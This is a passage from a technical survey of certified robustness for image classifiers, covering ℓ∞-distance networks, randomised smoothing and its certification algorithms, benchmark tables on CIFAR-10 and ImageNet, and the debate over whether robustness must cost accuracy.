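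Since this holds for every neuron in a layer, the largest change among the layer's outputs is also at most 0.1. The layer is therefore 1-Lipschitz in the ℓ∞ norm, and so is any stack of such layers. The certified radius is then half the margin, which can be computed in a single pass through the network. The same construction fails with ℓ2 distances, because in a layer of four identical ℓ2-distance neurons, an input change of 0.1 in the ℓ2 norm could change all four outputs by 0.1, which is a change of 0.2 in the ℓ2 norm.

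Training these networks is difficult because the ℓ∞ distance depends only on the input value furthest from the corresponding value in w, so the others receive no gradient. *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (2021) describes how to address this by training with ℓp distances for finite p, which spread the gradient over many inputs. SortNet, an extension from 2022, takes a weighted sum of the sorted absolute differences, with weights whose absolute values sum to at most 1. It remains 1-Lipschitz but can use more than the largest difference. Researchers have also used ℓ∞-distance layers in a model for heart signals.

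### Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10

Melis and colleagues report the table's figures for AD-CERT and SortNet, and De Palma reports those for CC-Dist. The other rows show the retuned networks of Kaulen and colleagues, who list two settings for each method. The table gives the higher of the two certified accuracies. Every network except SortNet uses ReLU, and each of the two budgets has separately trained networks.

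| Method | No attack, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | No attack, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AD-CERT (2026) | 79.21% | 65.08% | 53.69% | 35.84% |
| CC-Dist (2026) | 81.55% | 64.60% | 55.13% | 35.52% |
| MTL-IBP, retuned (2026) | 79.87% | 64.54% | 54.18% | 35.27% |
| SABR, retuned (2026) | 80.15% | 64.44% | 54.93% | 34.96% |
| CROWN-IBP, retuned (2026) | 76.33% | 60.94% | 52.47% | 34.41% |
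| IBP, retuned (2026) | 69.18% | 55.99% | 50.98% | 35.35% |
| SortNet (2022) | 67.72% | 56.94% | 54.84% | 40.39% |

At 2/255, the four leading methods are within 0.7 percentage points of each other in certified accuracy, which is too close for a firm ranking. CC-Dist averaged 64.43% over six training runs, with a 95% confidence interval of ±0.24. Researchers in this field also commonly tune their settings on the test images, which inflates the results. When Kaulen and colleagues tuned on separate validation images instead, the networks were consistently worse at 2/255.

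At 8/255, progress with ReLU networks has almost stopped. AD-CERT certifies about half a percentage point more images than well-tuned IBP, although its ordinary accuracy is 2.7 points higher. A better verifier could add at most 0.85 points to the AD-CERT network's certified accuracy, because its true robust accuracy lies between the 35.84% already certified and the 36.69% that remains under attack. At 2/255 the range is wider, from 65.08% to 68.39%.

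SortNet still leads at 8/255, four years after publication. Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models*, increased its certified accuracy to 41.78% by adding ten million generated images to the training data. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks have fundamental limitations at this budget. On TinyImageNet at 1/255, however, SortNet certifies only 18.18% of images, while the retuned MTL-IBP certifies 30.67%.

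SortNet's certificates also take much less computation. De Palma estimates that verifying CC-Dist on the CIFAR-10 test set at 2/255 takes about 30 hours on one graphics processor. Kaulen and colleagues spent 1,311 hours verifying their selected MTL-IBP networks at 2/255, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Reducing the limit to 100 seconds cut the total to 208 hours and left the set of best networks unchanged. They recommend designing networks that are quick to verify, instead of raising certified accuracy with longer time limits.

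## Randomised smoothing: a guarantee from a vote over noisy copies

Lipschitz constants and interval bounds come from analysing a network's layers, so they work well only for networks built or trained with that analysis in mind. Randomised smoothing treats the network as a black box. It adds random noise to many copies of an input, runs the network on each copy, and returns the class with the most votes. If one class wins clearly, a theorem gives a distance within which no change to the input can alter the winner. The theorem holds for a classifier of any size or design, and smoothing was the first method to provide certificates for full-resolution ImageNet photographs.

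### The smoothed classifier and its radius

Let f be the original network, called the base classifier, and let η be Gaussian noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ in every input value. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f is most likely to give under this noise:

g(x) = the class c with the highest probability P(f(x + η) = c)

Write p_A for the probability of the winning class and p_B for that of the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that g returns the same class for every perturbation with an ℓ2 norm below

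R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p. It is 0 for p = 0.5, 1.28 for p = 0.9 and 2.33 for p = 0.99.

Certification procedures usually estimate only p_A and assign all the remaining votes to the runner-up, which simplifies the formula to R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9, the certified radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. If the runner-up were also known to have a probability of only 0.05, the radius would be 0.73.

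For a fixed p_A, doubling the noise doubles the radius. But noise also makes images harder to recognise, which lowers p_A. Cohen and colleagues measured this trade-off on ImageNet, choosing the best of three noise levels for each radius:

| ℓ2 radius | Accuracy without attack | Certified accuracy | Best σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.50 |
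| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.00 |

A perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of 1 could change one pixel value by all 255 levels, or 1,000 values by 8 levels each.

### The worst possible base classifier

Suppose there are two classes and the certifier knows only p_A. An attacker who adds δ to the input moves the centre of the noise from x to x + δ, which may reduce the share of votes for class A. To prove the theorem, one finds the lowest share that any base classifier with the same p_A could give class A after this move.

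*Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing* (2023) describes the worst classifier as one that assigns class A to the points that are likely under the noise around x but unlikely under the noise around x + δ. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result in statistics, makes this exact. In the form that *UniCR* (2022) gives, the worst classifier assigns class A to the points with the lowest ratio of the probability density around x + δ to the density around x, until their total probability around x reaches p_A. No other region with that probability around x has a lower probability around x + δ.

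For Gaussian noise, this ratio depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of δ. The worst classifier therefore has a flat decision boundary perpendicular to δ, at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from x. Moving the centre of the noise towards that boundary leaves class A with a share of

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable stays below z. Class A keeps its majority as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A). In the example with σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9, a perturbation of norm 0.4 can reduce the share to 0.685 at worst, and one of norm 0.64 can reduce it to 0.5.

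Earlier proofs by Lécuyer and colleagues and by Bai Li and colleagues gave smaller radii. Proving a larger radius than this one would require knowing more about f, because the classifier with the flat boundary has the same p_A and changes its prediction just beyond this radius.

For a linear classifier with two classes, the certified radius equals the true distance to the boundary. In the first section's linear example, the input (3, 4) lies 2 units from the boundary. With σ = 1, the noise leaves it on the correct side with probability Φ(2), or 0.977, so the certified radius is Φ⁻¹(0.977) = 2.

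### The same radius from a Lipschitz constant

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, derive the radius from a Lipschitz bound instead. The probability of each class under noise averages the base classifier f over a region around x, so it changes gradually with x even where f's own answer changes abruptly at the decision boundary. For σ = 1, they prove that this probability has a Lipschitz constant of at most √(2/π), or about 0.8.

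Used directly, that bound gives poor certificates. Even a unanimous vote would have a certified radius of only 0.5/0.8, or about 0.63, since a share of 1 could fall to a half over that distance. In reality, a share close to 1 falls much more slowly than one close to a half. Applying Φ⁻¹ corrects for this by stretching the scale near 0 and 1. The transformed score of each class,

s_c(x) = Φ⁻¹(P(f(x + η) = c))

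has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ.

A perturbation δ can therefore lower the winner's transformed score by at most ‖δ‖/σ and raise the runner-up's by at most as much. Their difference shrinks by at most 2‖δ‖/σ, so the prediction cannot change while ‖δ‖ is below (σ/2)(s_A − s_B), which is the formula for R. The divisor is 2 rather than the √2 used for Lipschitz networks because this bound applies to each score separately, not to the whole list of scores. Smoothing turns any classifier into one with a known Lipschitz constant, which the designer sets by choosing σ.

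### Estimating the vote

Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a neural network, so the certifier estimates it from a sample. Cohen and colleagues' algorithm works as follows:

1. Run the base classifier on a few noisy copies, such as 100, and choose the most frequent class.
2. Draw fresh noise, run the base classifier on many more copies, such as 100,000, and count the votes for the chosen class.
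3. Compute a lower confidence bound on that class's probability. The bound exceeds the true probability with a chance of at most α, usually 0.001.
4. If the bound is above 0.5, return the class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

The second batch of noise has to be new because a class that wins the first batch may have won partly by luck, and counting the same votes again would overstate its probability. If the first batch leads to the wrong choice, the second will usually produce a bound below 0.5, and the algorithm abstains.

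If the chosen class gets 9,092 of 10,000 votes, the lower bound at α = 0.001 is about 0.9, which gives a radius of 0.64 when σ = 0.5. The raw share of 0.909 would have given 0.67, so allowing for sampling error reduces the radius by only about 0.03.

Using a lower confidence bound from a finite sample reduces the certified radius much more when the vote is nearly unanimous. If all n copies get the same class, the lower bound on that class's probability is α^(1/n). With 10,000 copies and α = 0.001, this is 0.99931, and Φ⁻¹(0.99931) is about 3.2. No input can then receive a radius above about 3.2σ, even if the base classifier gives the same answer everywhere.

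| Noisy copies, all in agreement | Largest certified radius at α = 0.001 |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.5σ |
| 1,000 | 2.5σ |
| 10,000 | 3.2σ |
| 100,000 | 3.8σ |
| 1,000,000 | 4.3σ |

Each tenfold increase in computation raises the maximum certified radius by less than the previous one did. In plots of certified accuracy against radius, the curve drops abruptly to zero at this maximum.

### What the error rate means

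The certificate is probabilistic because the certifier might draw unusually favourable noise. At α = 0.001, certifying 10,000 images would produce at most ten false certificates on average. This bound holds for every input, including one an attacker has chosen, provided the attacker cannot predict or select the noise. Certifying the same image repeatedly and keeping the largest radius would invalidate the bound.

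Lowering α, the chance of a false certificate, reduces the certified radius only slightly. With 100,000 unanimous votes, reducing α from one in a thousand to one in a million lowers the largest radius from 3.8σ to 3.6σ. Cohen and colleagues also found that certified accuracy on ImageNet was not very sensitive to α. For most uses, the computing time is a more serious drawback than the chance of a false certificate.

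Predicting a class without a radius needs far fewer copies. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues used 100 copies per prediction. Each prediction took 0.15 seconds, and 65% were correct. The algorithm abstained on 12% of images, compared with 4% for 1,000 copies and 1% for 10,000. An attacker can look for a perturbation just inside the certified radius that makes the vote almost even. The smoothed classifier's true prediction does not change, but the algorithm will often abstain. If abstaining is harmful, the certifier has to require a lead large enough that the attack cannot cause an abstention, which reduces the radius.

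### Noise in training and noise at test time

Training on noisy images acts as a smoothness penalty, as an earlier section explained, and may make a network harder to fool, but it does not provide a certificate. The smoothing theorem gives a certified radius only for the smoothed classifier, which takes a vote over noisy copies of each input. A user who wants the guarantee therefore has to run the vote for every prediction in operation.

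Voting without noise training gives valid certificates, but few of them. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) reports that a CIFAR-10 network trained on clean images had a certified accuracy of 4.8% at a radius of 0.25, with σ = 0.5. Noise training increased this to 51.8%, and on ImageNet it increased certified accuracy from 0.4% to 52.7%.

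Ordinary networks fail because the noise is much larger than the perturbations it protects against. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5 on the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image has a typical ℓ2 norm of 0.5 × √3072, or about 28. That is over 40 times the certified radius of 0.64 in the earlier example. Training only on clean images does not prepare a network to recognise such noisy inputs.

### Adversarial training for the smoothed classifier

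Salman and colleagues combined smoothing with adversarial training. Their method, SmoothAdv, looks for perturbations that fool the smoothed classifier rather than the base network. To make gradients available, it replaces the votes with the average probability that the base network gives the correct class over several noisy copies. The attack raises the loss

−log(average probability of the correct class)

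by projected gradient descent. Training then updates the base network on noisy copies of the perturbed image.

Averaging the losses instead of the probabilities makes the attack much weaker. Suppose there are two noisy copies. One perturbation gives the correct class a probability of 0.999 on one copy and 0.001 on the other, and a second perturbation gives it 0.3 on both. An attacker who maximises the average loss would choose the first perturbation, because its average loss is 3.45 and the second's is 1.20. But the second does more damage to the smoothed classifier, because it reduces the correct class's average probability to 0.3, while the first leaves it at 0.5. SmoothAdv averages the probabilities before taking the loss, which gives 0.69 for the first perturbation and 1.20 for the second, so maximising its loss selects the more damaging one.

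The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, with the best network chosen separately for each radius.

| Training | Radius 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only (Cohen and colleagues) | 61% | 43% | 22% | 13% | 7% |
| SmoothAdv | 73% | 58% | 38% | 29% | 18% |
| SmoothAdv with ImageNet pretraining and extra unlabelled images | 81% | 63% | 37% | 29% | 18% |

Extra data helped mainly at small radii. On ImageNet, SmoothAdv increased certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 49% to 56%. Smoothing a base network trained with ordinary adversarial training gave noticeably lower certified accuracy than SmoothAdv. Adversarial training is still a heuristic here, because the proof relies only on the vote, but it makes the vote more decisive.

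SmoothAdv takes a lot of computation because every attack step processes several noisy copies. Salman and colleagues used up to eight copies and ten steps in training on CIFAR-10. When they attacked trained networks, the attack with one copy per step was weaker than ordinary PGD on the base network, and adding copies strengthened it up to about 128.

These results compare well with those of Lipschitz networks. On CIFAR-10, SmoothAdv reached 58% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5, while the best figure reported earlier for Lipschitz networks was 49.0% at the smaller radius of 108/255, or 0.42. On ImageNet at radius 1, Cohen and colleagues' ResNet-50 certified 37% of images, while the much larger LipNeXt, with two billion parameters, certified 22.4%. Cohen and colleagues tested only 500 ImageNet images, so their figure is uncertain by about four percentage points either way, but this is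 much smaller than the gap between the two models. Brau and colleagues nevertheless argue for Lipschitz networks because they give a deterministic certificate after a single forward pass.

### Maximising the radius and removing the noise

Training can also increase the certified radius R directly, because the formula for R becomes differentiable when average probabilities replace votes. *MACER* (2020) uses this to train without searching for adversarial perturbations. It measures success by the average certified radius, with misclassified images counted as zero. With σ = 0.25, the average was 0.556 on CIFAR-10 after 61.6 hours of training, and 0.544 on ImageNet after 117.9 hours.

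MACER trains much faster than SmoothAdv but is still slow. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) says that MACER can increase the average certified radius by 10–20% but increases training computation more than tenfold, presumably compared with plain noise training.

Denoised smoothing avoids retraining the classifier by placing a denoising network in front of it and treating the two together as the base classifier. The theorem holds for any base classifier, so the certificate is valid even if the denoiser works badly. A poor denoiser only makes the vote closer, which reduces the radius. *Certified PEFTSmoothing* (2024) calls this a practical way to avoid training from scratch, and studies an alternative that adapts a pretrained classifier to noise by fine-tuning a small number of parameters.

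Diffusion models, a type of image generator, are well suited to denoising because they are trained to remove Gaussian noise at many levels. The designer can select the level that matches σ and remove the noise in one step. This makes certification slower, because every noisy copy has to pass through the diffusion model as well as the classifier. The diffusion model may also add details that were not in the original image, turning some votes towards the wrong class.

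### Making certification faster

Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies to certify each image. On a single graphics processor, this took 15 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds for an ImageNet image. At that speed, certifying ImageNet's 50,000 validation images would take more than 1,500 hours.

A certifier can save time without weakening the guarantee by stopping once more votes would hardly change the radius. This requires a confidence bound that holds no matter when the certifier stops, and Vaclav Voracek proposed such bounds in 2024. In Lin and colleagues' tests with noise-trained networks, Voracek's method cut the time per image from 9.8 to 1.2 seconds on CIFAR-10 and from 123.5 to 24.9 seconds on ImageNet. Certified accuracy at radius 0.25 changed by less than one percentage point on both datasets.

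Two methods from 2026 promise larger savings, but their guarantees are weaker. Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026), in *RRISE*, replace the vote with a second network, called a surrogate. They run the base classifier on 10,000 noisy copies of every training image and train the surrogate to predict the vote shares from the clean image alone. For a new input, one pass through the surrogate gives an estimated share q for the winning class. The method then subtracts a safety offset and calculates

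R = σΦ⁻¹(q − offset)

Park and colleagues set the offset by comparing the surrogate's estimates with real votes on a separate set of images. Preparing the training votes takes a lot of computation, so the method saves computation overall only after about 50,000 to 100,000 inputs. Compared with voting methods that stop early, it starts to save computation on CIFAR-10 after about 180,000 to 210,000 inputs.

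The paper's main results allow a failure rate of 25%, far above the usual 0.1%. At 25%, the offset subtracted from the estimated share is 0.02 on CIFAR-10, so with σ = 0.25 and an estimated share of 0.95, the certified radius is 0.37. At a failure rate of 1%, the offset rises to 0.40 and the radius falls to 0.03. On CIFAR-100, the offset at 1% is 0.76, so even an estimated share of 1 leaves only 0.24. This is below one half, so no input can be certified. Yet the paper's tables list the same certified accuracy, 33.91%, at every failure rate. That figure cannot include the offset at the stricter rates, so the reported match with ordinary smoothing, to within 0.84 percentage points, is weak evidence about the certificates.

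Another difference is that RRISE's failure rate is an average over inputs that resemble the calibration images, whereas the error rate of a real vote applies to each input separately. An attacker's inputs need not resemble the calibration images. The theorem guarantees that the smoothed classifier's prediction stays the same within the certified radius, but this guarantee does not cover the surrogate. A system that always answers with the surrogate may therefore change its answer within that radius.

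Lin and colleagues' method, Laplace-bridged smoothing, needs no surrogate training. It approximates the network's internal features as a linear function of the noise and calculates the resulting distribution of scores. It then replaces that distribution with a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over lists of probabilities, and samples from it instead of running the network again. On a large graphics processor, the time to certify an image fell from 9.8 to 0.7 seconds on CIFAR-10 and from 123.5 to 10.8 seconds on ImageNet. On a Raspberry Pi 4, a small computer, it fell from 690.9 to 1.4 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image with a compact network.

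The confidence bound in this method covers the error from sampling the Dirichlet distribution, but not the error from using that distribution in place of the real votes. Lin and colleagues prove that this second error is small when the scores vary little under noise, but their bound on it contains an unknown constant. The certified radius does not account for this error.

Their own results suggest that the error is large. For CIFAR-10 networks trained without noise, the approximation gave a certified accuracy of 83.4% at radius 0.25 and σ = 0.5, while a direct count of 100,000 votes gave 4.8%. The correct class must win at least 69% of the votes to certify that radius, and the count confirmed such a majority for very few images. Sampling error cannot explain a gap this large. The linear approximation is a likelier cause, since it is reliable only for small noise and the noise here has a typical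 norm of about 28. Most of these radii are therefore not valid certificates for the smoothed classifier.

### Small changes to every input value

Dividing a certified ℓ2 radius by √d, where d is the number of input values, gives a certified ℓ∞ radius. On CIFAR-10, certifying an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255 this way requires an ℓ2 radius of about 0.43, and a budget of 8/255 requires about 1.74.

Smoothing does well at 2/255 but falls behind at 8/255. At 2/255, Salman and colleagues' best network had a certified accuracy of 68.2% and an ordinary accuracy of 86.2%, both higher than those of any interval-trained network in the previous section, although those networks have deterministic certificates. For the larger perturbation, Salman and colleagues certified about 25% of images at an ℓ2 radius of 1.75, compared with 35.84% for AD-CERT and 40.39% for SortNet at 8/255.

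The noise needed for larger budgets explains the decline. If the correct class wins 90% of the vote, an ℓ2 radius of 1.74 requires a σ of about 1.36, while pixel values range only from 0 to 1. For a standard ImageNet input, which has 150,528 values, a budget of 8/255 would require a σ of about 9.5. Few images would remain recognisable under that much noise. Lin and colleagues used a different conversion to ℓ∞ and also obtained small radii, which they attribute to theoretical limits.

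Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images can tolerate more noise, because neighbouring pixels repeat much of the same information. Enlarging an image from 56 × 56 to 224 × 224 pixels replaces each pixel with a block of 16, and averaging the block reduces the noise by a factor of four. The designer could then use four times the σ and get four times the ℓ2 radius. The ℓ∞ radius would stay the same, because √d also grows by a factor of four. This works only if the extra values are redundant, so the number of inputs alone does not determine how well smoothing will perform.

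### Which classes lose accuracy

Voting over noisy copies can also remove a class that the base network classifies perfectly. Suppose the input is a single number and a class occupies a strip of width w, with another class on both sides. Even at the centre of the strip, the smoothed classifier returns the strip's class only if more than half of the noisy copies stay inside the strip, which requires w to be greater than 1.35σ. With σ = 0.5, the smoothed classifier assigns any strip narrower than 0.67 entirely to the neighbouring class.

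The effect depends on the shape of each class's region. A flat boundary between two classes stays where it was, as in the linear example, but a class's region shrinks if the boundary curves around it. The shrinkage can be severe in high dimensions. A spherical region needs a radius of about σ√d for even its centre to keep its label, and for CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5 that radius is about 28. Training with noise can reshape the regions to reduce these losses, but not necessarily equally for every class.

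An average over all classes can hide such losses. If a medical classifier kept its accuracy on common diagnoses but stopped recognising a rare one, its overall certified accuracy would hardly change. Developers therefore need to measure accuracy for each class at each noise level before they deploy a smoothed classifier.

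## Smoothness compared with adversarial training on images

Published figures can make smooth networks look more robust than adversarially trained ones because the two are measured against perturbations of different sizes. On CIFAR-10, Hu and colleagues certified 81.7% of the test images with a Lipschitz network, for perturbations with an ℓ2 norm of up to 36/255, or about 0.14. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) reported 75.28% accuracy for an adversarially trained network under attacks that could change every colour value by up to 8/255. Those changes can have an ℓ2 norm of up to 1.74, about 12 times as large.

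### What a fair comparison needs

A comparison of two defences has to use the same norm and perturbation budget. The networks should also be similar in size and trained on similar amounts of data, since both strongly affect robustness. *Robust Alignment* (2026) lists a small CIFAR-10 network, PreActResNet-18, that keeps 50.09% accuracy under AutoAttack, the ensemble of four attacks by Croce and Hein. A far larger network, trained on hundreds of millions of generated images, keeps 73.71%. Both networks were trained on adversarial examples, so accuracy can differ by more than 20 points within a single family of methods. A smoothness penalty that reaches 52% on a small network may therefore be a good method, even though it is far below the record.

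Testers should also add attacks designed for the defence in question, because AutoAttack always runs the same four. If the defence takes a vote over noisy copies of the input, for example, the attack should target the average prediction over those copies, as SmoothAdv does. Reporting both accuracy under attack and certified accuracy for every network makes the comparison clearer, because the first is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy and the second is a lower bound.

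Some experiments described earlier come close to these conditions because they compared training penalties with adversarial training on the same architecture. Qin and colleagues' local linearity penalty did a few points better than adversarial training on CIFAR-10. The curvature penalty CURE did a few points worse, as did Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues' gradient penalty on ImageNet. With equal networks and data, the best smoothness penalties are roughly as good as adversarial training, though none of these networks has a certificate.

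### Converting between norms

An ℓ∞ budget of ε allows every point in a cube around the image. The sides of the cube are an ℓ2 distance of ε from the image. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the corners are ε√3072, or about 55ε, away.

| ℓ∞ budget | Largest ℓ2 norm it allows | ℓ2 radius that it fully covers |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 0.22 | 0.004 |
| 2/255 | 0.43 | 0.008 |
| 8/255 | 1.74 | 0.031 |

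An ℓ2 certificate has to reach the corners of the ℓ∞ ball to cover the whole ℓ∞ budget. Converting an ℓ∞ guarantee to an ℓ2 one is just as wasteful. A network that resists every change of up to 8/255 per value is guaranteed to resist ℓ2 perturbations only up to 0.031, because a larger one could change a single colour value by more than 8/255. That radius is less than a quarter of the usual test radius for Lipschitz networks.

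*On Lipschitz Regularization of Convolutional Layers using Toeplitz Matrix Theory* (Araujo, Negrevergne and colleagues, 2021) matches the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms by volume. For CIFAR-10, an ℓ2 ball with a radius of 0.8 has about the same volume as the ℓ∞ cube with a radius of 8/255. This is a reasonable way to choose budgets of similar difficulty, but the two regions hardly overlap. A random point in the cube has an ℓ2 norm of about 1.0, so it lies outside the ball, while a random point in the ball usually exceeds the cube's limit of 8/255 in dozens of colour values. Robustness in one norm is therefore weak evidence of robustness in the other, and the only reliable comparison is to test both networks in both norms.

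### The record under attack

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained the network with 73.71% accuracy under attack. The previous record was about 71%. Without an attack, the network classifies 93.68% of test images correctly. It has more than 300 million weights and was trained on 300 million different generated images, mixed seven to one with real ones. Training used the TRADES loss with ten PGD steps per image.

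Amini and colleagues raised the figure to 75.28% without retraining the network. Before each activation function, their method replaces every value within a set threshold of its channel's average with that average. For example, if the average is 2 and the threshold is 0.3, all values between 1.7 and 2.3 become 2. This removes many of the small shifts that an attack produces inside the network. Ordinary accuracy fell only from 93.68% to 93.63%.

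The method does the opposite of a Lipschitz constraint. When a value rises from 2.29 to 2.31, the output jumps from 2 to 2.31, so the operation has no finite Lipschitz constant. Its slope is zero inside the band, which hides the gradient from an attacker. Amini and colleagues acknowledge this gradient masking, but report that robustness also improved against attacks that do not use the network's gradients, and that attacks adapted to the method removed only a little of the gain. However, the improvement over Bartoldson and colleagues' network is 1.6 percentage points, so a slightly better attack could eliminate it.

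*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) still lists this network as the most robust on CIFAR-10, although the CIFAR-10 models it compares date from 2024 or earlier.

### Accuracy under attack beside certified accuracy

The table compares the two kinds of result on CIFAR-10 at equal or similar budgets.

| Norm and budget | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 75.28% (Amini and colleagues) | 41.78% (Altstidl and colleagues) |
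| ℓ2, 0.5 | 87.28% (Amini and colleagues) | 63% (Salman and colleagues) |
| ℓ2, 108/255 or 0.42 | – | 55.8% (Hu and colleagues) |

The ℓ∞ gap is more than 33 percentage points. Weak proofs for the certified networks explain little of it, since even a perfect verifier would add less than one point to AD-CERT's result. Training for certification also greatly lowers accuracy on unattacked images. AD-CERT classifies 53.69% of them correctly, a far smaller share than the adversarially trained record holder gets right under attack.

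The record holder's true robust accuracy is much less certain. The 75.28% is an upper bound, and there is no useful lower bound because verifiers can prove very little about adversarially trained networks, even small ones. Researchers have attacked this kind of network for years, so the true accuracy is unlikely to be far below 75.28%, but it could be. Anyone who needs a figure that no future attack can lower has to accept a less accurate network.

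Under ℓ2, certified accuracy is closer to accuracy under attack. The 63% certified accuracy comes from randomised smoothing. Hu and colleagues' Lipschitz network certifies fewer images, even at a somewhat smaller radius, but its certificates are deterministic and need only one forward pass.

### More data and larger networks

Bartoldson and colleagues studied how far adversarial training could go with more resources. They trained networks with between 6 million and 316 million weights on datasets of up to 100 million generated images, and fitted the formula

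loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of weights, D the number of training images, and the other letters are fitted constants. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow. E is the loss that remains however large both become. Better generated images reduce both B and E.

The fit suggests that the network and the dataset should grow at about the same rate. The previous best network was too large for its data. A network less than a third of its size, trained on more images with the same amount of computation, did about one percentage point better.

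The formula also predicts that accuracy under attack levels off near 90%, even with perfect generated images. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance this way would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 H100 processors. Their best network took a little over 10²¹. The extrapolation is very uncertain because it spans almost nine orders of magnitude, but it strongly suggests that progress will need better methods as well as more computation.

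To find out why accuracy might level off, Bartoldson and colleagues had three members of their team and GPT-4, a language model that accepts images, try to classify the 2,629 attacked images that their best network got wrong. The people's average accuracy was 25 percentage points lower than on the same images before the attack. The team judged 727 of the attacked images invalid, meaning that they no longer clearly showed the labelled class. In 39% of these, most of the people made the same mistake as the network.

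If people had classified all the other attacked images correctly, their average accuracy on the full test set would have been 90.46%, close to the predicted plateau. Without the invalid images, the network's accuracy under attack rises to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%. The study is small and its participants knew the project, but the finding matters for any method tested at 8/255. A perturbation of that size sometimes changes what a person sees in a small image, and a classifier that agrees with people will then count as wrong.

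Lipschitz networks also benefit from more data. According to Brau and colleagues, Prach and Lampert found in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) that doubling the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5% to certified accuracy. If this means five percentage points, a network that starts at 70% would reach 100% after six doublings, so the trend must end at some point. Long before then, each further gain requires as many new images as the training set already contains.

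Hu and colleagues found that larger Lipschitz networks need the extra data. On the original CIFAR-10 images, increasing their network from 64 million to 256 million weights lowered its certified accuracy at a radius of 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%, which they attribute to overfitting. Adding generated images raised the larger network's accuracy to 54.9%. The same images helped less at the smaller radius of 36/255, where certified accuracy rose from 73.2% to 79.2%.

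### What robustness costs in practice

Bunzel compared 186 adversarially trained networks with ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture. The robust networks were less accurate on unattacked images by these average amounts:

| Dataset and budget | Loss of ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 3.5 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 7.6 points |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 8.5 points |
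| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 17.5 points |

About half of the comparisons use a related architecture because no figure existed for the exact one. With exact matches only, the CIFAR-100 loss falls to 14.0 points and the others change by at most about half a point. The true loss may be larger, because the leading robust networks also trained on generated images and the ordinary networks generally did not.

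These averages describe the methods of 2018 to 2024 and do not establish that robustness must reduce accuracy. With more data and larger networks, accuracy has risen on both attacked and unattacked images. The small network in *Robust Alignment* classifies 81.11% of unattacked images correctly, compared with 93.68% for Bartoldson and colleagues' network, which is also far more robust.

### The argument that robustness must cost accuracy

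*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras et al., 2018) gives an example in which no amount of data or computation removes the conflict between robustness and accuracy. The label is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input contains one strong value and thousands of weak ones. The strong value equals the label 95% of the time and is its opposite otherwise. Each weak value is random noise shifted very slightly towards the label.

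Suppose there are 3,072 weak values, as many as a CIFAR-10 image has, each with an average of 0.054 times the label and noise of standard deviation 1. Each one alone predicts the label correctly only 52% of the time, but their sum is right 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can change every value by 0.108 can move the averages to −0.054 times the label, which makes the sum wrong 99.9% of the time. The attacker cannot turn the strong value from 1 into −1 with a change of that size, so a classifier that uses only the strong value is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

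The argument for a necessary cost has these premises:

1. Weak features together predict the label better than the strong features do.
2. The attacker's budget is large enough to make the weak features look as they would for another class.
3. To be more accurate than the strong features allow, a classifier has to follow the weak ones where the two disagree.
4. Real images resemble the example in these respects.

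In this example, a small gain in ordinary accuracy can cause a large loss of accuracy under attack. An attacked input with a correct strong value looks just like an unattacked input with a wrong one, since the strong and weak values disagree in both cases. The classifier cannot distinguish the two, and correct strong values are 19 times as common as wrong ones. Each percentage point of ordinary accuracy gained by following the weak values therefore lowers accuracy under attack by 19 points. A classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy can have at most 19% accuracy under attack.

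Tsipras and colleagues' reasoning is sound for their example, where the noise makes the two classes overlap completely, but whether it applies to images is disputed. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020), Yang and colleagues argue that changes within the usual budgets cannot make an image of one class look like an image of another. They measured the ℓ∞ distance between CIFAR-10 training images of different classes and found that even the closest pair is about 0.21 apart, nearly seven times the 8/255 budget.

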